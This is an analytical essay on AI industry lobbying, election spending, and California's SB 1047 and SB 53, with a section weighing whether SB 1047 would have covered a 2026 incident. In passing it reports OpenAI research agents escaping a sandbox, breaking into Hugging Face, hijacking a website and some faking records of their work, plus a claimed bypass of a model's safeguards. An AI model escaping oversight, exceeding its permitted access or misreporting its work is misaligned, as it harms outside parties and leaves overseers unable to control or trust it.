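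The causes of other incidents that spring were even less clear. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's property, but it was not clear that they had been aiming at him. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic's staff as "punishment" for what he claimed was a theft. In a Gallup survey reported by Fortune, about a third of young people said that AI made them angry, which a Gallup researcher attributed partly to the shrinking job market.

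After the attack, Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer replied by citing warnings of catastrophe from Altman himself and the other heads of AI companies. Altman had been giving such warnings since 2015, so Lehane's complaint about dangerous ideas would apply to his own chief executive. Andreessen had told his readers that slowing AI down was a form of murder.

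## What do opponents of regulation stand to gain, and how do both camps spend on politics?

Andreessen has said that people who are paid to warn about AI are probably "bootleggers," and Huang has accused chief executives who talk to governments of advocating for themselves. Both men have also talked to governments, and both have made a great deal of money from AI. Their financial interest is as good a reason to distrust their reassurances as a salary is to distrust someone's warnings.

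Yandle's model also applies to campaigns against regulation, which can bring together people who sincerely believe that technology makes everyone better off and firms that would earn less under the rules. Andreessen may well have both the sincere belief and the financial interest.

### Four interests and four replies

Andreessen's firm, a16z, advocates for start-ups but has also invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, which train large models. A law that slowed frontier developers could therefore cost the firm money even if it exempted every small company.

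Ben Horowitz was open about his firm's motive in December 2023, when he wrote that its partners were "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would judge candidates by their support for technology. He and Andreessen also argue that America's lead in technology depends on start-ups, and that what is good for their investments is therefore good for the country.

Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer, so it would gain little by helping one of them shut out the others. Its sales depend on how much they all spend. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, data centres brought in $51.2 billion of its $57 billion in revenue, and a slower pace of training would probably delay some orders. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replied that the public also has an interest in this spending, because making AI safer takes investment too.

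A slowdown that limited how fast each company may improve its models would keep Meta behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but one that capped capabilities would let it catch up. Meta's interest in state law is simpler, because it builds data centres in the states and runs social networks that many of them want to regulate. Brian Rice, Meta's head of public policy, gives a different reason for the company's political spending. He says a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatens American innovation (Quartz).

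Sacks made AI policy while he owned shares in AI companies. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The count is broad because almost any software company now has some tie to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had no conflict of interest, that he had followed the government's ethics rules, and that his public service had cost him money.

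Anthropic and OpenAI also have a stake in what they recommend, so comparing interests doesn't favour either side.

### Can an essay reveal a motive?

If interests shape what executives say, their statements should change when their circumstances do. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for such changes. He listed 19 people with power over how companies fund and build AI, and collected the longer essays, op-eds and book chapters they had published since 2017. He then chose two texts by each of the seven who had written the most: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Khosla, Suleyman, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and the investor Hemant Taneja.

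He read these 14 texts for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complicated social problems. A sentence gets points for the doctrine if the writer, for example, promises a utopia, dismisses a risk or proposes a technical fix, and points against it if the writer admits a risk or proposes another kind of remedy, such as a law. Each label is worth one or two points, and the totals are per 1,000 words.

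Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that call technology the engine of progress, worth two points each, and four that put efficiency first, worth one point each. It earns 16 points, or 8 per 1,000 words. If its replies to critics add 2 and its admissions of risk subtract 5, its final score is 5. A second measure shows how one-sided the essay is by dividing the smaller side, here the 5 points subtracted, by the total of 15 points added and subtracted.

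Both of Andreessen's essays were extreme and one-sided, and his manifesto was the only text that admitted no risk. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety plan leaned heavily the other way. Five of the seven authors scored higher on their later text than their earlier one.

Pichai's score rose sharply. In 2020 he argued in the Financial Times for regulating AI, writing that "good regulatory frameworks will consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability", and the article scored slightly against the doctrine. In 2025, writing about a summit in Paris, he said that successful policy deals with risks without holding back innovation, and his score was strongly in favour. Between 2020 and 2025, ChatGPT started a commercial race, and Trump replaced President Biden's safety order with one about removing barriers.

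A cynic would say that Google liked regulation until it might hurt the company. Pichai may also have changed his mind, or he may have been addressing a different audience, since the hosts of the Paris summit wanted to talk about opportunity. Pérez-Urbina warns that two texts can differ without a change in conviction.

The scoring also doesn't measure sincerity. An engineer would earn points for the doctrine by proposing a better test for dangerous behaviour, and a lobbyist would earn points against it by proposing a useless law. The study provides little evidence about the critics, because Huang and Zuckerberg were on the list of 19 but not among the seven, Sacks was not on the list, and Andreessen's two essays came out only four months apart.

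### When their own government restricted a model

People reveal more about their commitment to a principle when their own side breaks it. Andreessen, Horowitz and Sacks all supported Trump in 2024, and in May 2026 that support seemed to be benefiting them. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks and other technology billionaires had persuaded the president to back away from an executive order on AI.

Three weeks later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were now under export controls. Anyone outside the United States, and any foreigner inside it, needed approval to use them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models*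 (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export-control law because it covered people who merely used a model.

On 13 June Sacks, who had left his White House post, accused Anthropic of being reckless in releasing Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, Semafor reported. After that, Sacks criticised the policy. He reminded readers on X that Trump had promised to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

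Sacks applied his principle to a president he supports, which counts in his favour. It counts for less because he attacked Anthropic when it was the only target and defended the principle after the restrictions had spread to OpenAI.

Anthropic was in an awkward position too, since it had asked for the government to be able to block models and then objected when the government blocked Anthropic's. It replied that officials should have this power, but under a law whose process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, 2026). It also argued that almost no company could release a new model if one narrow way around the safeguards were enough for a recall. Both points are reasonable, but the technology analyst Evans (2026) made fun of the safety advocates who had spent years asking for restrictions and then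 said "not like that". He thought the people in technology who had recommended voting for Trump were no more consistent.

Dean Ball, another ally of the president who had advised the administration on AI, called the order "baffling", because the same government was making it easier to sell advanced chips to China while it cut off America's closest allies from Anthropic's models (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Evans put the number at around 100 companies and agencies.

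The episode weakens the case for having no AI law. Investors had opposed licensing because they feared officials would decide who could use a model. Without a statute, officials still made that decision by letter, and the companies had fewer protections than a licensing law would probably have given them.

### Who pays for the campaigns?

Both camps have also tried to influence who writes such a law. They work mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but some nonprofits can campaign on issues and give money to super PACs without naming their own donors.

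Leading the Future, the largest AI network, started in August 2025 with $100 million in promised funding. It planned to back candidates from both parties and to follow Sacks's approach to regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Leading the Future's official filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows that it took in $50.3 million in its first four and a half months. Half came from a16z, on behalf of Andreessen and Horowitz, and nearly all the rest came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The company Perplex AI gave $100,000.

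Early in 2026, a16z and its founders gave another $25 million, which was all the lead committee raised that quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The filings collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show $80.8 million, so the larger figure may include pledges or money given to an affiliated nonprofit.

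Brockman fits neither camp neatly. He paid for a campaign against stricter rules, and then in November 2026 he and Altman called for limits on how capable AI may become. He could reconcile these positions by saying he wants one national law, which is also the network's stated aim. OpenAI says he gives his own money and that the company is staying out of the elections.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) has given the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, $40 million in two equal gifts, on condition that it not use the money to influence the election of any candidate. But spending Anthropic's money on research and advertising can free more of the nonprofit's other donations for elections. Amodei and five of his employees also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

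The safety camp has been more secretive about its donors than its opponents have. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors other than Anthropic. The nonprofit would not name those donors, which looks bad because it lists transparency as its top AI issue.

Leading the Future names its donors but is less open about whom it pays. It sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an investigation by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions.

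Meta has concentrated its political spending on state elections. It put $65 million into four super PACs, including one for Republicans and one for Democrats, and began with races in Texas and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*.

| Network | What it wants | Reported election spending | Largest known target |
|---|---|---|---|
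| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | $37.6 million in 50 races | $8.2 million against Alex Bores |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | $23.3 million in 14 races by October 2026 | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Meta's committees | State politicians friendly to AI | $1.9 million by June 2026 | State races in Texas and Illinois |

The figure for Meta comes from an unsigned online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, and may leave out money that appears only in state records.

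The spending goes to lobbying as well as super PACs. Six companies, including Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 307 lobbyists between them in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*.

### What did the money change?

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million on Bores.

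AI money spent supporting Bores exceeded the AI money spent against him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. So Leading the Future had kept the author of an AI law out of Congress without getting an opponent of such laws nominated instead. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

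A super PAC can look more powerful than it is by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, reported winning 86 of its 93 races in 2026 (92%). In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%), where its money might have mattered.

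Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was about $5 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that on the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

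But these defeats don't prove that the money had no effect, or that voters were punishing the industry. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network had backed in close races lost. A strong year for Democrats is enough to explain that pattern. The Texas Tribune (2026) also found that some of the networks' advertisements in Texas did not mention AI, so many voters may not have known which industry was paying for them.

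Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how the same candidate would have done without it. The economist Steven Levitt came close in a 1994 paper on U.S. House elections. He compared races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so their personal qualities stayed roughly the same while their spending changed. He found that spending had very little effect on the result. But he studied general elections, and money may have more effect in a primary, where voters know less about the candidates and can't choose by party.

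Political spending can also influence legislators through fear. A legislator who has seen a network spend $8 million against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and nobody can count the bills deterred this way. White thinks that much of the crypto industry's influence in Congress came from such fear, and that losing has reduced it.

### Fifty state laws or one?

Leading the Future mainly wants preemption of the states' AI laws. The argument for preemption is good. A company that puts a model online offers it in every state at once, so it may have to follow 50 sets of rules, and the strictest state in effect sets the rules for the others. If a lawyer needs 100 hours to deal with each state's law, all 50 take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. That work would burden a start-up most.

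The cost of complying with state laws depends more on how much they differ than on how many there are. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law, for example, so a developer that complies with one already meets most of the other's requirements. All 50 states have their own laws on telling customers about stolen data. Congress has never replaced them, and companies manage to comply, though they complain. The argument for preemption is therefore strongest when state laws conflict and Congress has a reasonable law to replace them.

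In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to back the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it as "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*.

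On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, though opposition to the ban was smaller than that count suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once his compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn had collapsed and the ban was bound to lose. Leading the Future started the following month.

After another attempt in Congress failed that autumn, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked Sacks and another adviser to draft a law for Congress.

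Huang had visited the Capitol a week earlier and said that state-by-state rules would halt the industry and that federal regulation would be wisest. Nine months later he wanted no new laws. Someone who asks for a federal law only while the states are acting may just want fewer rules.

The order did not stop the states, because a president can't repeal a state law. New York and Illinois both enacted AI safety laws after it. In June 2026 Trump and leaders in Congress were again promoting a ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to the campaign group Demand Progress in *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026). Anthropic asked them not to block state rules until federal standards existed, according to a headline in The American Bazaar. However, Anthropic's own leaked draft would have overridden some of those rules.

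By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table lists them alongside what executives had already said about such rules.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Positions in the industry |
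|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Anthropic circulated a draft of its own that made models harder to block |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Altman first asked for licensing, then opposed required approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Amodei wants embedded evaluators and speed limits; Zuckerberg wants each lab to set its own pace |

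All three would leave stronger state laws in force, the opposite of what Leading the Future has spent its money on. But none has passed, and even if the SAFE AI Act did, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

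## Has the industry's case against regulation made the public more or less safe?

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so the effects of the industry's arguments are easiest to see in California. The arguments could have affected safety by changing the law, what the public and officials believe, or whether insiders and critics speak out.

Comparing the text of the vetoed bill, SB 1047, with the incidents of 2026 can show where it would have applied. It can't show what would have happened if investors and executives had never made these arguments. Newsom might have vetoed the bill anyway. If he had signed it, companies might have fought it in court for years, or Congress might have overridden it.

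### Would SB 1047 have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

SB 53, the law California passed instead, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives such reports, told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers must report most incidents only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophe causes harm. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.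 That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and some agents faked records of their work. OpenAI could still argue that the attack did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

The table shows how the main duties that SB 53 dropped or weakened would have applied to the attack, assuming the models were large and expensive enough for SB 1047 to cover them.

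| Duty in SB 1047 | Did it cover experiments? | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care, starting before training, to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | Yes | Might have led to better containment |
| Do not use or release an unreasonably risky model | No, it exempted training and "reasonable evaluation" | Probably none |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | Little, because OpenAI did not know about the attack |
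| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Might have warned the state about earlier escapes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 | Yes | Uncertain, since the first audit could have come after July |
| Write a safety plan that outsiders can check | Yes | Indirect |

The duty of care is the provision most likely to have prevented the attack, but it covered only critical harms, such as mass casualties. The attorney general would have had to argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face posed a risk of harm on that scale.

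The reporting duty would probably have made more difference. In SB 1047, the California Legislature defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and made no exception for tests. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Its agents hijacked a German website that same month, but the hijacking became public only in September. A prompt report in May would have given the state about two months' notice. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the attorney general's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control.

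OpenAI could also have avoided reporting this incident, because the requirement covered only incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. A report would not have stopped the agents on its own, since officials would have had to understand it and then persuade the company or a judge to act.

An audit would have been most useful after the attack. METR and Redwood Research's investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to look into how well OpenAI had investigated its own security failures. SB 1047 would have given auditors a right to the unredacted material they needed and let the attorney general demand their full report.

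The bill also required safety plans detailed enough for an outsider to tell whether a developer had followed them. That might have prevented the early 2026 dispute over OpenAI's ambiguous plan. In September, the Midas Project made a new accusation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

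Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress at the time, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. His claim is probably right, but the bill would not necessarily have prevented the attack. Based on the bill's text alone, the veto probably deprived the public of some early warning and a fuller investigation, and possibly of better containment.

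SB 1047 would have done less about the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5. The bill applied only to companies, individuals and other nongovernmental bodies, so it could not have made the institute turn off internet access during the test.

### Did the critics make better laws possible?

Critics of SB 1047 can answer that nobody knew how to comply with it. *Newsom Backtracks on AI Rules*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls the bill's concepts "extremely ambiguous" and an invitation to endless litigation. The table gives this some support, since the duty of care and the ban on risky releases both depend on what a court would consider reasonable.

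There is also a case for starting with a modest law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that governments can entrench ineffective rules if they act too soon and leave people exposed if they wait. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can guide later laws. One author has since joined Anthropic. SB 53 also has a useful requirement that SB 1047 lacked. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

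New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Illinois restored the annual audit. If other states pass similar laws too, California's weaker law may eventually protect more people than a stricter one that no other state copied.

But vagueness doesn't explain everything California dropped, because the audit and the shutdown switch were among the clearest duties in SB 1047. Late amendments to SB 53 removed provisions including independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

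The claim that criticism made later laws passable also needs qualifying. Both houses of the legislature had already passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and only the governor's veto stopped it. The industry had lobbied for that veto, so it deserves little credit for later accepting a bill he would sign.

Since the attack, Newsom and OpenAI have both moved towards stricter rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

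The attack happened after the EU had begun regulating the most capable general-purpose AI models, but it doesn't show that strict laws fail. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of these models to reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. However, the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026, and the rules apply to models on the European market, whereas most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

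### What do the public and officials believe?

The industry's arguments do not seem to have persuaded most Americans. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Most (58%) said not far enough, while 21% said too far.

In a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in the spring of 2025, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. The poll was taken before the incidents of 2026.

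People can tell a pollster that they favour safety without giving anything up, and their support for a particular bill depends heavily on how the pollster describes it. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter regulation, found that far more Californians supported SB 1047 than opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that the bill would burden start-ups and could drive companies out of the state, and found more opponents than supporters. Most respondents in both polls had probably never heard of the bill.

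There seems to be no published experiment in which people read an argument by Andreessen or Huang and then rate an AI law. The closest evidence comes from research on climate change. Van der Linden and colleagues (2017) asked 2,167 Americans to estimate what percentage of climate scientists believe that humans are causing climate change. The average estimate rose by about 20 percentage points among people who were told the figure is 97%, and fell by about 9 among people who were shown a petition denying the consensus. It stayed roughly the same among people who saw both.

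A reassuring message can therefore cancel out a warning even if it is less persuasive on its own. This result may not apply to AI, because AI researchers really do disagree about the danger.

Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy and found that stories engaged them about as well as expert information did. Comparing AI to hammers and jet airliners may therefore have helped the industry in legislatures, whether or not the comparisons are sound.

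Some officials adopted the industry's view. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the attack that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the reward-based training he blames for the attack.

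Accusing a rival of bad faith could also backfire on the whole industry. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who trusted an industry less, such as the fuel industry, were more likely to want the government to regulate it. These studies show that distrust and support for rules go together, but not that one causes the other. If Sacks persuades people that Anthropic's warnings are a ploy, they may want stricter rules for every AI company. Politics also matters. In a 2023 German survey reported in *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), support for legal limits on AI depended strongly on people's political views and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate.

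### Is this what tobacco and oil companies did?

In 1954 American tobacco companies published a "Frank Statement" in hundreds of newspapers, saying there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer. A tobacco executive later explained the strategy in a memo, writing, "Doubt is our product." Supran and Oreskes (2017) found a similar pattern at ExxonMobil, which acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans in 80% of the internal documents they studied but in only 12% of its paid newspaper editorials.

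Like the tobacco companies, opponents of AI rules have demanded proof before the government acts, predicted lost jobs and questioned their critics' motives. But honest people use these arguments too. The tobacco companies were dishonest because they publicly denied what their own scientists had told them.

No comparable documents have emerged from Andreessen, LeCun or Huang, who seem to believe what they say. Doctors in the 1950s could also count the smokers who were dying of lung cancer, but an AI catastrophe is still a forecast. And many of the executives with the best access to frontier models, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, have signed a public warning that AI might kill everyone, whereas tobacco executives in 1954 signed no such warning about cigarettes.

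The comparison with tobacco is more useful for promises about safety. Tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes to worried smokers, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had falsely marketed them as less harmful. The California Attorney General makes a somewhat similar accusation against OpenAI, alleging that it warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while misleading the public about its own safeguards. If he is right, a company can be honest about a danger and still mislead people about what it is doing to prevent it.

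Tobacco also provides a precedent for Anthropic's position. Philip Morris, which made Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would help the best-known brand. The law may well have helped Philip Morris, but it also banned most flavoured cigarettes.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

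In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, which had helped draft the bill and had criticised OpenAI's plans to restructure as a for-profit company. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and Calvin separately. OpenAI asked for all documents about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*.

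OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Musk. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind its critics, because Encode had sided with Musk early on. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said that using a sheriff to serve them was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but only commented on how it should fit with other standards. Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation and said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it.

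Kwon's explanation could justify questions about money from Musk, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's documents about a transparency bill. Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026).

Encode had only three employees, and free legal help saved it thousands of dollars or more. The Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover it because of news reports about the dispute, according to Futurism.

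Neither group stopped criticising OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so. But nobody can count the people who saw what happened and decided to keep quiet. The subpoenas were one company's legal tactic, so they are not evidence against a16z's or Nvidia's arguments.

### Which insiders does the law protect?

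California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report that their employer has broken the law. It doesn't cover contractors, or employees who report something dangerous but legal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that both gaps matter in AI, because companies often use contractors to test their models and creating new risks may not break any law.

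SB 1047 would have closed many of these gaps. It would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, and let people report an unreasonable risk of critical harm even when the company had broken no law.

SB 53 closes fewer of the gaps in whistleblower protection. It forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Luskin (2025) criticises the law's limits but welcomes its protection for internal reports and its requirement that companies post notices of employees' rights at work. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. The final version covers only employees whose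 job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and engineers who notice a problem in another team's work.

Even a protected employee has to judge how bad the danger is. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An employee who saw agents escaping from a test in May 2026 would have had to decide whether that could lead to harm on that scale, or whether OpenAI had broken some other part of the act.

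Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before he published his posts about the company. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have protected the posts, because both protect only reports made to officials or within the company.
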